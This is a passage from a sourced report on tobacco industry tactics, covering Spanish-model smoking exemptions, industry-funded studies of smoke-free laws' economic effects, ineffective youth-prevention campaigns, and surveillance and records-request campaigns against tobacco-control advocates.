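Parts of the programme became law in Spain, which had been involved in it since 1996. In 1999 Philip Morris chose Spain as one of five countries to pilot Traditional Hospitality, a version for small bars and restaurants that did not separate smokers from non-smokers. The company hired a public relations agency, J.A. Llorente & O. Cuenca, to run Traditional Hospitality in Spain and Courtesy of Choice in Latin America. It also paid for an economic study which suggested that a proposed bill would reduce Spanish restaurants' revenue by 7 percent.

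Spain's tobacco law, which took effect in January 2006, banned smoking in most workplaces. Owners of bars and restaurants smaller than 100 square metres could choose whether to allow it, and most did. Larger venues had to ban smoking or provide a separate area for it. As Schneider and colleagues point out, the rule for small venues resembled Traditional Hospitality and the rule for large ones resembled Courtesy of Choice. The German Cancer Research Center's *The Spanish Model of Non Smoker Protection in Hospitality Venues* (2008) attributes the exemption to the tobacco lobby and the Spanish association of restaurant, café and bar owners. The exemption let customers smoke but still barred staff from smoking at work.

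Hospitality groups and cigarette companies then recommended the Spanish law to other governments. In Uruguay, a tobacco company attacked the new ban with advertisements about "Spain and the freedom to choose". Many countries adopted similar exemptions based on floor area.

| Place | In force | Venues that could allow smoking throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | from 2006 | up to 100 m² |
| Denmark | from 2007 | up to 40 m² |
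| Austria | from 2008 | one room, under 50 m² (80 m² in some cases) |
| Most German states | from 2008 | one room, under 75 m² |
| Greece | 2009–2010 | up to 70 m² |
| Croatia | from 2009 | up to 50 m² |
| Switzerland | from 2010 | up to 80 m², unless a canton was stricter |
| Netherlands | from 2010 | up to 70 m², run by the owner alone |

Other places, including Mexico, Bolivia and the Czech Republic, allowed smoking rooms or smoking venues without a limit on size.

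The resemblance does not prove that Philip Morris was behind all these laws. Schneider and colleagues themselves report that the company had not run its programmes in Austria, Croatia, Germany or Switzerland. It had stayed out of Germany to avoid offending the national manufacturers' association. German cigarette lobbyists, the liberal party and the hotel and restaurant association all argued for the Spanish model, but the Federal Constitutional Court took the decisive step. It ruled in July 2008 that a complete ban would be constitutional, but that states could also exempt small one-room pubs that served no prepared food and admitted no minors. Such exemptions also have an ordinary explanation, because if a law lets large pubs build smoking rooms, owners of one-room pubs will complain that they cannot compete. A government can respond by either exempting small pubs or abolishing smoking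 rooms.

Spain removed all the exemptions for bars and restaurants from its smoking law in January 2011, after studies of the law's effects and reports of successful bans in Ireland and the United Kingdom. Bavaria had done the same after a referendum in 2010. By then, opponents of the Dutch ban were citing a "German model", and the Netherlands lifted its ban for more than 3,000 of its roughly 5,500 bars.

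### Did bans cost businesses money?

Cigarette companies relied on the claim that smoke-free laws hurt business to recruit restaurants and bars. In an early test of that claim in 1992, Glantz and Lisa Smith used tax records to compare four Californian cities that had banned smoking in restaurants with four that had not. They found that restaurants in the cities with bans gained a larger share of retail sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restaurant Smoking Bans Good for Business, Study Says*.

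Many more studies followed. In *Summary of Studies Assessing the Economic Impact of Smoke-Free Policies*, Scollo and Lal (2004) collected all those they could find in English. By August 2002 their list contained 97 studies from eight countries that reported or predicted an effect on trade. Two researchers classified each study by its methods and conclusion. A third repeated the classification without knowing who had funded the studies or what the comparison was for. All three agreed on the conclusion of every study but one.

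They graded the studies against four standards. A good study used objective data, such as tax receipts or employment figures, and covered several years before the law as well as the whole period after it. It used statistical methods that could separate the law's effect from existing trends and random variation. It also accounted for changes in the wider economy.

| Source of funding | Studies | Concluded that bans reduced trade | Met all four standards | Peer-reviewed |
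|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry or groups it supported | 31 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Others | 60 | 0 | 21 | 23 |
| Unknown | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the studies that found a loss had asked owners or customers what they thought had happened or would happen. The 30 percent figure for Beverly Hills came from the same kind of question. An owner who opposes a ban may honestly remember the empty tables and forget that business is always slow in January. None of the 21 studies that met all four standards found a loss, and four found a gain.

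Funding predicted the result even among studies of the same kind, so poor methods do not explain the whole difference. In Scollo and Lal's list, none of the independent researchers who surveyed owners or the public concluded that trade had fallen. The industry's surveys all led to the opposite conclusion, except for two surveys of the public. One likely reason is that a company could commission several surveys and publish only the ones that helped its case.

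Health researchers could also have left unwelcome results unpublished, and the people who analysed the list were not neutral. One of them, Glantz, had written several of the studies. But tax receipts are public, so the companies could have used the same records to show a loss if there had been one. Philip Morris did not seem to believe there was. A 1994 company presentation, attributed to vice president Tina Walls in the State of Oklahoma's *Quotes from Internal Tobacco Industry Documents*, says the economic arguments had no credibility with the public and that this was not surprising, since "our dire predictions in the past rarely came true".

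### What the owners feared

The owners did not have these studies in 1987, and they had a lot to lose. Beverly Hills had 123 restaurants with combined sales of $135 million in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restaurants Weigh Ban on Smoking*. An owner with average sales who believed the 30 percent figure would have expected to lose about $330,000 in sales a year. He had probably heard the figure from his own trade association, which he had no particular reason to distrust.

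The evidence counters the fear that restaurants and bars as a whole would lose money. Bars have more reason to worry than restaurants because more of their customers smoke, but *Smoke-Free Law Associated With Higher-Than-Expected Taxable Retail Sales for Bars and Taverns* found that bars in Washington State did better than expected after the state's law took effect.

City-wide sales figures can hide losses at individual bars. After Corvallis, Oregon, banned smoking in bars in 1998, researchers found no measurable change in alcohol sales. But income from video poker fell, which hurt a few bars slightly, and some smokers moved to places nearby. In Chico, California, sales at places licensed to serve alcohol rose by 10.3 percent in 1997, the year the city's bars went smoke-free. All of the growth came from places that served only beer and wine. Sales at bars that also served spirits were already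 falling before the ban and continued to fall. Owners of those bars would have noticed the falling sales after the ban, and city-wide growth would not have reassured them.

Gambling businesses had the best evidence for their fears. *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies* (Nian, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of hotels, casinos and other tourist businesses, excluding any funded by the tobacco industry. Of these, 28 found no effect or a gain, five found mixed effects and four found losses. One study of gaming machines in Victoria, Australia, found a significant fall in revenue, although it began to rise again after four months. Lal, who had helped compile the earlier list, co-wrote that study, which suggests that researchers on the health side publish losses when they find them. In Illinois, casino admissions fell in the first quarter after the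 ban, but a study covering 18 years found no significant long-term loss.

Hotels worried most about foreign visitors. In 1994 the general manager of the Beverly Hills Hotel warned that a strict new ordinance could cost the city's hotels $7 million because European and Asian guests would stay away. The council rejected the ordinance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Council Rejects Strict Anti-Smoking Law*. But Hawaii saw no decline in hotel occupancy or visitor spending in the five years after its law, and Caribbean countries with smoke-free laws did not lose tourists. Some Californian hotels did report an initial fall in revenue when they went smoke-free. Almost all the studies come from rich countries, so the evidence is weaker for hotels elsewhere.

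Owners were also right that uneven rules could hurt them, as the transfer of $3,000 from one Hamburger Hamlet to another suggests. One Los Angeles restaurateur said his group did not oppose a ban on smoking, only "a ban on smoking in Los Angeles". That is an argument for a wider law, and the California Restaurant Association used it to support one. Preemption could also have made the rules uniform, but much weaker. The cigarette companies preferred preemption, and on this question their interests differed from the restaurants'.

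Politicians found the owners' stories more persuasive than the studies. *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke* (Bryan-Jones and Chapman, 2006) draws on interviews with 21 politicians, officials, advocates and others in New South Wales, Australia. The state had banned smoking in restaurants in 2000 but still exempted bars and clubs. The hotel and club associations had by then replaced the tobacco companies as the main public opponents of a ban, and the hotels' association had acknowledged receiving tobacco industry support. One political adviser said that hearing a lobbyist forecast losses was very different from hearing about a relative "who has his entire business attached to a pub". Political donations may have mattered too. Nearly everyone interviewed thought so, except the two political advisers.

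Owners also argued that the decision should be theirs, which studies of sales can't settle. "I should have the right to decide how to run my business," said John Indrieri, who managed the Regent Beverly Wilshire hotel. This argument has some force for customers, who can choose another restaurant. It is much weaker for employees, who may not easily find another job, and governments already limit what owners may expose their staff to. The Dutch exemption of 2010 applied only to bars whose owners worked alone and so exposed no employees, but the other exemptions based on floor area also covered small bars with staff.

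## Did industry youth-prevention campaigns reduce youth smoking?

No study has shown that tobacco companies' own youth smoking prevention programmes reduced youth smoking. The companies began running or paying for these campaigns against under-age smoking in the early 1980s. They could not say that they wanted children to smoke, and concern about children gave legislators a popular reason to restrict advertising and sales. Internal company papers show that executives valued the programmes mainly as a way to prevent legislation. Some studies found that teenagers who had seen the campaigns' advertisements were slightly more inclined to smoke, but it is unclear whether the advertisements caused this.

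### Booklets for parents

In May 1982 the Tobacco Institute wrote a 45-page proposal called "Responsible Living for Teenagers". It planned a booklet, "The Wisdom to Wait", and a 15-minute film making the same points. According to SourceWatch's *Proposal for an industry youth program*, the Institute also planned to preview the programme privately to key public officials and ask for their endorsement. In a confidential presentation from about the same time, the Institute said that a programme to discourage adolescents from smoking "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry". The presentation appears in *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012), a Surgeon General's report that reviews most of the research on these programmes.

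In 1984 the Institute began distributing a booklet, *Helping Youth Decide*, with the National Association of State Boards of Education. It encouraged parents to talk with their children about making responsible decisions but gave no specific advice on preventing tobacco use. A 1987 version dealt more directly with tobacco. The association withdrew in 1988 after disagreements about content, and the Institute set up its own foundation to continue the work.

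Lobbyists found the booklet useful. SourceWatch's *Helping Youth Decide* quotes a talk in which an Institute representative said colleagues had used it to help stop a ban on free samples in New Hampshire and a ban on transport advertising in Maryland. In California, an Institute witness testified about the booklet while the industry was fighting a half-cent cigarette tax that would have paid for anti-smoking education in schools. The tax failed. The speaker was boasting and may have exaggerated the booklet's role, but he clearly saw such victories as one of its purposes.

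The programmes took different forms but had much the same message. In a newspaper advertisement of April 1992, Philip Morris told parents that "smoking is an adult decision" and that young people smoke because their friends do. It offered parents a booklet called *Tobacco: Helping Youth Say No*. Parents and friends do influence whether teenagers smoke, but so does cigarette advertising, which the companies left out. They also avoided addiction and disease, the main reasons not to start.

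Calling smoking an adult decision may also make it more attractive to a teenager who wants to seem grown up. Two critics, DiFranza and McAfee, warned in 1992 that the Institute was presenting tobacco as a "forbidden fruit". In 1996 DeBon and Klesges asked seventh-graders at six Memphis schools to rate the approaches in the Institute's booklet and in one from the American Lung Association. The pupils rated the Lung Association's approach more effective on six of seven topics, including peer pressure and decision-making, which were the Institute's main themes. They preferred the Institute's approach only on the argument that under-age smoking is illegal. These ratings don't show whether either booklet affected smoking.

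### How Philip Morris defined success

The clearest evidence of the youth campaigns' purpose is a 1991 Philip Morris memo by Joshua Slavitt, who managed political issues for the company. ASH's *The smoke filled room* quotes his "ultimate means for determining the success" of the industry's youth initiative. These included fewer laws proposed or passed to restrict sales and marketing, and the "passage of legislation favorable to the industry".

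For *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002) analysed nearly 500 company documents and found no company study of whether the programmes reduced smoking, according to UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows*. They did find detailed assessments of the effects on public relations and legislation. In the mid-1980s, for instance, the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes as a legislative tool. The memo would matter less if the companies had studied the effect on smoking, because an issues manager could be expected to think about legislation while another department measured that effect.

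Other industry documents support this reading of the memo. A Tobacco Institute discussion paper of January 1991 listed ways the youth programme would help discourage advertising restrictions, including strengthening the belief that peer pressure, not advertising, causes youth smoking, and "seizing the political center and forcing the anti-smokers to an extreme". In a 1995 draft speech, Philip Morris president James Morgan warned of "severe marketing restrictions in a very short time" unless the industry showed it was acting on under-age sales. Another Philip Morris executive wrote that year that shaping action on the issue would mean "protecting our industry for decades to come", as quoted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Master Settlement Agreement Provisions Relating to Cigarette Company “Anti-Youth-Smoking” Efforts*.

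The executives carefully checked only the programmes' effect on regulation. They may have hoped that the programmes would also reduce youth smoking, and none of this proves that they wanted children to smoke.

### Signs in shop windows

By the late 1980s, many states were passing laws against selling tobacco to minors. In 1990 the Tobacco Institute started the "It's the Law" campaign, which gave shops stickers, badges and training materials about the legal age. The Institute's president told state governors in 1992 that it had distributed over a million items to thousands of shops.

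Researchers tested the programme by sending young people to buy cigarettes. In Massachusetts in 1991, DiFranza and Brown found that only seven of 156 retailers were taking part. Six of those seven were willing to sell to minors, as were 131 of the other 149. Seven shops are too few to compare sales usefully, but the low participation suggests that distributing a million items had not achieved much. A larger test in 1996 compared 40 shops in "It's the Law" or similar programmes with 40 that took part in none. Young people aged 12 to 17 made 480 attempts to buy tobacco, and the participating shops were just as likely to sell to them as the others.

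Philip Morris took over "It's the Law" in 1994 and made it part of a new programme, "Action Against Access", the next year. The company promised to withhold the fees it paid for shelf space from retailers caught selling to minors. Shops valued these fees, so losing them could have been a real penalty. But two years later the company had penalised only 16 retailers. At least four states sent it lists of convicted retailers, and it did not respond.

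Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris later testified that the company had withheld payments several hundred times nationwide. She also said that many states had no system for reporting violations, and cited an audit by Warren Rudman, a former senator. Her complaint was fair for some states, but it does not explain why the company ignored those that did send lists. Rudman's audit also found that Philip Morris had not fully implemented the programme and that retailers did not take it seriously.

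The companies' next campaign, "We Card", began in 1995. Californian data from 1998 and 1999 showed that shops with the industry's signs sold to minors about as often as shops with no signs, and more often than shops with government signs. Shopkeepers who put up government signs may already have been more careful, so the signs may not explain the difference. Even so, these data offer little support for the Tobacco Institute's 1996 claim that "We Card" was making "a measurable difference". The Institute used that claim to argue that the FDA did not need to restrict tobacco advertising near schools.

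The shop programmes had clearer political benefits. In a confidential 1992 report, the Tobacco Institute described paying allies among convenience stores to report new local ordinances and help fight them, and said that "It's the Law" played "a helpful role". In 1997 it credited the "We Card" coalition with helping to pass "reasonable" state laws on youth access, which preempted stronger local ones.

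Some bills that the industry supported would also have made the age limit harder to enforce. DiFranza and Godshall reviewed bills on under-age sales that the industry's supporters had introduced in 12 states. Some required proof that a shopkeeper had intended to sell to a minor. Others barred everyone except the police from testing whether shops sold to minors, which would have stopped researchers from doing studies like DiFranza's.

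### "Think. Don't Smoke"

In December 1998, a month after the Master Settlement Agreement, Philip Morris began "Think. Don't Smoke", a national television campaign for children aged 10 to 14. A second campaign, "Talk. They'll Listen", followed in 1999 and urged parents to discuss smoking with their children. Lorillard ran its own campaign, "Tobacco Is Whacko if You're a Teen", whose slogan implied that tobacco was more acceptable for adults.

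Philip Morris spent an average of $100 million a year on youth prevention from 1998 to 2004. Between 1999 and 2003, adolescents saw about as much of Philip Morris and Lorillard's youth-prevention advertising as they did of all state and national anti-tobacco advertising combined. Adults saw more of the companies' advertisements than adolescents did, which makes sense for a campaign directed at parents but also suited a company that wanted voters and jurors to know about its efforts.

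Researchers could compare "Think. Don't Smoke" with "truth", a rival campaign that the American Legacy Foundation launched in 2000. The Master Settlement Agreement had created the foundation. The "truth" advertisements attacked the tobacco companies. In one, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from tobacco, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website.

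Matthew Farrelly and colleagues surveyed national samples of 12- to 17-year-olds by telephone, interviewing 6,897 before "truth" began and 6,233 others ten months later. They asked which advertisements the respondents had seen and checked the answers by asking for details. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely than others to intend to smoke and less likely to want cigarette companies to go out of business. Those who remembered "truth" were less likely to intend to smoke.

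This does not show that "Think. Don't Smoke" made anyone want to smoke. Teenagers who already liked cigarette companies, or already planned to smoke, may have paid more attention to a Philip Morris advertisement and remembered it better. Each round of the survey used different people, so it could not show whether a particular teenager saw the advertisement before or after deciding to smoke. The researchers were also not entirely independent, because *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002) was a report for the American Legacy Foundation, which was running one of the two campaigns being compared.

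In a 2006 study of 103,172 students in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades, Wakefield and colleagues used television ratings to estimate how much of each campaign had reached teenagers in the local media market during the previous four months, rather than relying on students' memories. They also controlled for students' backgrounds, cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and general media use.

The advertisements aimed at young people had no association with most outcomes, though eighth-graders with more exposure to them were slightly more likely to intend to smoke (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no difference). Tenth- and twelfth-graders with more exposure to the advertisements aimed at parents thought smoking less harmful, approved of it more, and were more likely to have smoked in the past month (odds ratio 1.12, 95 percent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.19). If 20 percent of students smoked,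 a ratio of 1.12 would correspond to a rise to about 22 percent, which is a small difference for one student but would mean many more smokers nationwide.

Wakefield and colleagues suggested that older teenagers reject advice that comes through their parents. This is plausible, but cities with more of the advertising may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. They also tested several outcomes in different age groups, which makes it more likely that a few small associations appeared by chance. The study is therefore better evidence that the advertisements failed to help than that they did harm.

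Experiments can establish cause more firmly because researchers decide who sees which advertisements. Pechmann and Reibling randomly assigned 1,725 ninth-graders in California to watch a television programme containing different advertisements. Advertisements about social pressures, the tobacco companies' usual theme, did not significantly reduce students' intention to smoke, even when a health agency had made them. Advertisements showing young victims of serious disease did reduce it. Henriksen and colleagues tested 832 Californian high school students and found that tobacco companies' prevention advertisements improved attitudes towards the industry. Both experiments measured reactions soon after a single viewing, so they can't show the effect of years of advertising.

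Youth smoking fell sharply between 1997 and 2002, while Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign was on the air. The decline alone does not show that the campaign worked, because the "truth" campaign and higher cigarette prices came in the same years. Philip Morris scaled down "Think. Don't Smoke" after Farrelly's study appeared in 2002 and ended its campaign for parents after Wakefield's appeared in 2006. The company deserves some credit for both decisions, although in 2008 it was still saying that the campaign for parents had worked.

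### A good course with the wrong sponsor?

The companies' support for Life Skills Training is harder to judge, because they did not design this school course or control its content. Gilbert Botvin of Cornell University developed it with public research grants. The course taught children to resist peer pressure and to handle anxiety and low self-esteem, and unlike the Institute's booklets, it covered the health effects of smoking. Trials found that it reduced smoking, and in 1997 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, named it as one of two school programmes that worked.

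*Avoiding "Truth"* (Mandel, Bialous and Glantz, 2006) traces how Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson came to promote the Life Skills Training course. In 1998 an industry task force decided that the course met "all of our objectives". In a presentation the following year, Philip Morris explained one of those objectives. It had low credibility and wanted to move youth prevention away from campaigns that exposed the industry's conduct, such as California's, and towards "positive youth development", in which it could be a partner. Only three of the course's 12 units were mainly about tobacco, and the unit on advertising did not discuss the companies' history of marketing cigarettes to the young.

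The two companies hired APCO, a public relations firm, to get the course into more schools. West Virginia accepted $4.5 million to teach it across the state for three years. The state's schools superintendent, Henry Marockie, first told schools about "special funds" without naming the companies, though they were soon named at a press conference. The companies later paid him to chair a policy board for the project's evaluation. By December 1999 the course had reached 75,453 pupils in 572 schools. APCO did not invite proposals from schools that had raised concerns about tobacco money.

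Botvin was interested in the money but wanted to keep his distance from the companies. He did not want Philip Morris to pay directly for marketing, although the company did pay $6,302.75 for one magazine advertisement for the course, which did not carry the company's name.

The companies did pay for an evaluation of this course that measured smoking. Interactive Inc. followed 1,985 sixth-graders taking the course in 24 states, 2,452 taking it in West Virginia, and a control group of 547 who did not take it. After two years, 12 percent of the national group and 11 percent of the West Virginia group had smoked in the past month, and both figures had risen since the start. Because children smoke more as they get older, smoking could have risen even if the course was working. Comparison with the control group should have shown whether it was, because a successful course would have made the rise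 smaller than in that group.

Interactive did not report that comparison. It argued that the control group was too different from the others, but an appendix to its first report gave almost the same smoking rate for the control group (6 percent) as for the national group (7 percent). Even a Philip Morris manager called the control group problem "the most important methodological issue". The companies continued to promote the course without knowing whether it was reducing smoking in the schools they paid for. Mandel and colleagues treat the results as evidence against the course, but without a comparison the results can't show whether it worked.

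Pupils could still benefit from a good course that a cigarette company had paid for. West Virginia's schools got one that the CDC recommended, along with training for their teachers. The stronger objection is that states might pay for the course with money they could have spent on a campaign like "truth". The Master Settlement Agreement gave states a large sum that they could use for tobacco control, and most spent far less on tobacco control than the CDC advised. Philip Morris offered states matching grants of up to $1 million, hoping that they would eventually pay for the course out of their settlement funds. Mandel and colleagues could not determine how much settlement money, if any, went to the course. By 2007 Philip Morris had spent more than $37 million on it and reported that over a million pupils had taken part.

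The company used other respected organisations in a similar way. In 1999 it gave $1.7 million to the National 4-H Council, which runs youth clubs across the United States, for a smoking prevention programme. 4-H organisations in 27 of the 50 states refused to take part. Multinational tobacco companies also worked with educational charities and government ministries on youth smoking prevention programmes in Latin America. *Attempts to undermine tobacco control* found no evidence that those programmes reduced youth smoking either.

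### What the companies said in court

The companies used their youth programmes in their defence when states, smokers and the federal government sued them. Merlo acknowledged in one trial that people doubted the company's motives, because successful prevention would leave it without customers in 10 or 15 years. She said that if society no longer wanted cigarettes, "then so be it". Carolyn Levy, who ran the youth prevention department, said she and the chief executive had agreed that it would be "okay" if the market shrank.

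David Townsend, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, offered a more practical defence, saying that under-age smoking was bad for business because it led governments to restrict marketing to adults. This motive is believable and matches what Morgan wrote in 1995. But it gives a company a reason to look active whether or not fewer children smoke, because a programme that persuades legislators to leave advertising alone solves the problem Townsend described.

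Teenagers were also valuable to the companies. OxySuisse's *Key tobacco industry documents related to youth smoking* quotes a 1981 Philip Morris report that called today's teenager "tomorrow's potential regular customer" and noted that most smokers started in their teens. Under questioning, Levy said that by helping children "never" to start, she meant not until they were adults and could make a free choice. This was a more limited aim than the slogan suggested. Delaying smoking until 18 would still have been worthwhile if the programmes had managed it, because people who have not started by then are less likely to start at all.

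Michael Szymanczyk, Philip Morris's chief executive, said the advertisements did not mention disease because children already learned about the health risks at school and research had identified parents and friends as the important influences. Parents and friends do matter, but so do advertising and price, which the company set and could have changed directly. Pechmann and Reibling's experiment also suggests that images of serious illness can affect teenagers who have already heard about the risks.

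The witnesses offered little evidence that the programmes worked. They cited the money spent, the schools supplied and the roughly 90 percent of 10- to 14-year-olds who had seen the advertisements. Merlo said that 90 to 95 percent of the children who watched the advertisements understood the main message. Philip Morris had not tested them on 15- to 17-year-olds, who might have concluded that they were nearly old enough to smoke. The figures cited measure effort and attention, and similar figures would be equally weak evidence that AI companies' rules on teenage users work.

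Philip Morris had the means to study whether its youth-prevention programmes changed behaviour. It surveyed about 20,000 people aged 11 to 17 each year, or 180,000 between 1999 and 2007, about their smoking and their motives. The company said that a "firewall" kept this research away from its marketing staff. It acknowledged that employees rotated between the two departments, though this does not prove that marketers used the surveys.

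### The 2006 judgment and the 2012 report

In the federal racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler found that internal documents "suggest" the companies designed these programmes "for public relations rather than efficacy" (quoted in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Big Surprise*, 2023). She also compared the $110 million Philip Morris planned to spend on youth prevention in 2003 with the more than $7.1 billion it spent on sales incentives and promotions, or about $65 for every dollar of prevention. Much of the larger sum probably went on discounts for adults, so the ratio is weak evidence of how hard the company was trying to reach children. But lower prices also make cigarettes easier for teenagers to buy.

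The Surgeon General's 2012 report concluded that the companies' programmes had not been shown to affect how many young people started or continued to smoke. The evidence above supports that conclusion well. In its review of the studies, the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services went further, stating that the programmes were ineffective or even promoted smoking. The experiments and shop tests are good evidence that particular programmes were ineffective. The claim that they promoted smoking depends mainly on the surveys of recall and exposure, which are much less certain.

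### Juul goes to school

In 2018 Juul Labs, which made the most popular e-cigarette in the United States, began offering schools its own prevention curriculum. Many American teenagers were using its product, and the company faced growing criticism over its marketing. Liu and Halpern-Felsher examined the curriculum that year and found that it was not based on evidence. It did not adequately explain the harms of products like Juul's, or how the industry's marketing encouraged young people to use them. The Tobacco Institute's booklets had left out much the same information. This time health campaigners recognised the approach almost at once, and Juul dropped the programme after their criticism and bad press.

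## How did companies try to weaken the advocates themselves?

Cigarette companies had long known that health campaigners like Juul's critics could cause them trouble. From the 1980s they spied on advocacy groups, tied up their staff with records requests and complaints, tried to cut off their funding and looked for ways to set the groups against each other. These tactics used up advocates' time and made some officials cautious, but the companies failed to end the federal programme and the research project that they tried hardest to stop.

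### Project Sunrise

Philip Morris planned how to weaken tobacco control groups in Project Sunrise, a long-term effort to protect the social acceptability of smoking. PR Watch's *Philip Morris's Project Sunrise* dates the project to 1995–2006. In 1996, staff imagined increasingly grim scenarios for regulation and concluded that their opponents, the "antis", drew strength from their funding, credibility and unity. TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise* quotes the company's plan to look for ways to reduce the groups' funding, present them as extremists and "drive a wedge" between them.

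The plan included a strategy called Fair Play. *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food spaces* (Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) reports that it also involved studying the movement more closely and building relationships with "moderate" organisations. A moderate group that worked with Philip Morris would make the company look respectable, while a group that refused would look unreasonable. Advocates already disagreed about whether anyone should work with the industry, so the company did not have to create the division.

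Philip Morris carried out the friendly part of the plan openly. Under Michael Szymanczyk, it adopted the mission of being "responsible, effective, and respected", and the department behind "Think. Don't Smoke" began looking for partners to help teenagers stop smoking. In early 2001 it agreed to give the Caron Foundation, an addiction treatment centre in Pennsylvania, nearly $284,000 to teach a course designed by the American Lung Association. When the association learned who was paying, it refused to approve the project. *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) reports that Carolyn Levy of Philip Morris then apparently raised concerns about how such courses portrayed the industry. Caron compared several courses on that point. Philip Morris eventually paid $300,700 to provide 53 schools with a different course, which did not criticise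 tobacco companies.

Levy said her only aim was to find a course that worked. A company trying to repair its reputation would probably have wanted such partners even if it had no plan to divide anyone. This company gained a treatment centre as a partner, but the large health charity it might have separated from the others turned it down.

PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* also links the plan to the company's later support for a bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco, and argues that the bill gave Philip Morris most of what it wanted. But many health groups had wanted the FDA to have this power since the 1990s, so a group that supported the bill may simply have thought it was worth having.

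### Spies at the meetings

Tobacco companies were watching the movement long before Fair Play. *Tobacco industry surveillance of public health groups* (Malone, 2002) used internal documents to trace how they monitored two organisations, Stop Teenage Addiction to Tobacco (STAT) and INFACT, originally the Infant Formula Action Coalition. R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris monitored STAT from its founding in 1985 until the mid-1990s, according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry surveillance of public health groups* (2002). Intermediaries obtained materials under false pretences, and public relations staff attended meetings as spies.

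Rampton's *Big Tobacco Spied on Health Groups* names the firms involved in the spying. Fleishman-Hillard secretly recorded an anti-tobacco group's sessions. Burson-Marsteller, which created the National Smokers Alliance, took part for Philip Morris, and the Benchmark Research Group produced a "major intelligence report" for R.J. Reynolds. Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, the firm that proposed Get Government Off Our Back, specialised in gathering intelligence on activists. Carter's *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin* describes how the firm helped Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds damage tobacco control efforts, including the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty.

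Before Project Sunrise, the companies were already trying to portray advocates as "extreme", exploit their disagreements and "redirect the funding" of their organisations. Project Sunrise combined these older ideas into one plan. Malone concluded that surveillance "may" obstruct health campaigns. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, since a group that loses a vote can rarely tell whether its opponents won because they had heard its plans.

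In 1992, a spy who apparently worked for the Denver public relations firm Karsh & Hagan attended a coalition meeting in Fort Collins, Colorado, and wrote a report on it. The spy signed in as a student and dressed like one, with baggy clothes and a backpack. During the meeting, one of the advocates suggested sending their own spy to a smokers' rights group that met at a local restaurant. The visitor felt "extremely conspicuous", waited for a duller topic and left. In the report, the spy advised future "plants" to arrive late and leave early to avoid small talk.

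### The campaign against ASSIST

The Fort Collins coalition belonged to the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST), which the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society launched in 17 states in October 1991. The federal government planned to spend about $115 million on it over seven years. ASSIST paid state health departments and local coalitions to build support for smoke-free laws, higher tobacco taxes and limits on advertising and sales to minors.

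In June 1992 Susan Stuntz, a senior vice president of the Tobacco Institute, warned its executive committee that ASSIST could repeat California's experience in 17 more states. In California, councils had sometimes held so many hearings on one day that the industry could not attend them all.

In *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, White, Bero and colleagues analysed 166 industry documents about opposing the programme. Within five days of the programme's launch, the Institute had filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. States have similar laws. Thomas Briant, a Minneapolis lawyer who reported to the Institute, called the released records "like a road map". They showed which towns the coalitions would approach, when, and what restrictions they would propose.

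Briant noticed a second benefit. He telephoned the towns on the list and found that coalitions were contacting fewer of them than their grants required. He thought the "chilling effect" of the requests might be one reason. He had an interest in telling his clients that their money was well spent, but a report from Washington State supports his account. In 1995 Bob McAdam of the Tobacco Institute wrote that the coalition there had spent considerable time on a "crisis management plan" for the requests. Its members now said they would not contact legislators directly during the session.

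Answering the requests took a lot of work. Washington's health department supplied more than 5,000 pages, which took its staff 360 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's time. Massachusetts hired a half-time lawyer to handle the requests. Colorado's health department produced more than 6,000 pages, then another 5,000 or so that nobody collected. The companies also found it hard to keep up. In October 1995, Tina Walls of Philip Morris complained that the company's staff working on ASSIST were overwhelmed.

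The companies searched these papers mainly for evidence of illegal lobbying. The rules were confusing and changed several times. At first, state health departments could not use federal money to lobby Congress, but could use it to lobby state legislatures and town councils. In 1994 the Tobacco Institute helped pass a law barring federal contractors from using federal money to lobby at any level. The law took effect in October 1995 but did not cover existing contracts, so most of what the companies called illegal lobbying by ASSIST was still lawful, though the companies' allies complained about it anyway.

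| Place | Who complained | What officials found |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | A grocers' association | Dismissed 15 of 16 complaints; one group had not disclosed $40 of spending |
| Washington State | A tobacconist, with the Tobacco Institute paying his legal fees | The health department had failed to report the funding of four programmes and paid $2,500 |
| Colorado | The American Constitutional Law Foundation, which the Tobacco Institute paid $60,000 in 1995 | Three minor violations, including a mention of a tax measure in a newsletter |
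| Federal government | A House subcommittee, after R.J. Reynolds had sent questions to one of its members | Questioned one advertisement costing $1,470, which auditors later approved |

A complaint could do harm even if it failed. In November 1995 Briant told the companies that Minnesota's health department had put the whole project, including grants it had already approved, on hold while it investigated. The state's ethics board did not dismiss the complaints until the following February.

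In Colorado, the complaints named Walter Young, the state's ASSIST director, personally. He had helped plan a ballot measure to raise the cigarette tax by 50 cents, but had checked that state employees were allowed to do this until the measure was formally before the voters. He feared he would have to pay $50,000 for his defence, and the state's attorney general agreed to represent him only after his lawyer threatened to sue. Young's coalition had also made a mistake by keeping its files in the health department's offices and removing them the day after the industry's lobbyists asked to see them. A court ordered the coalition to hand them over.

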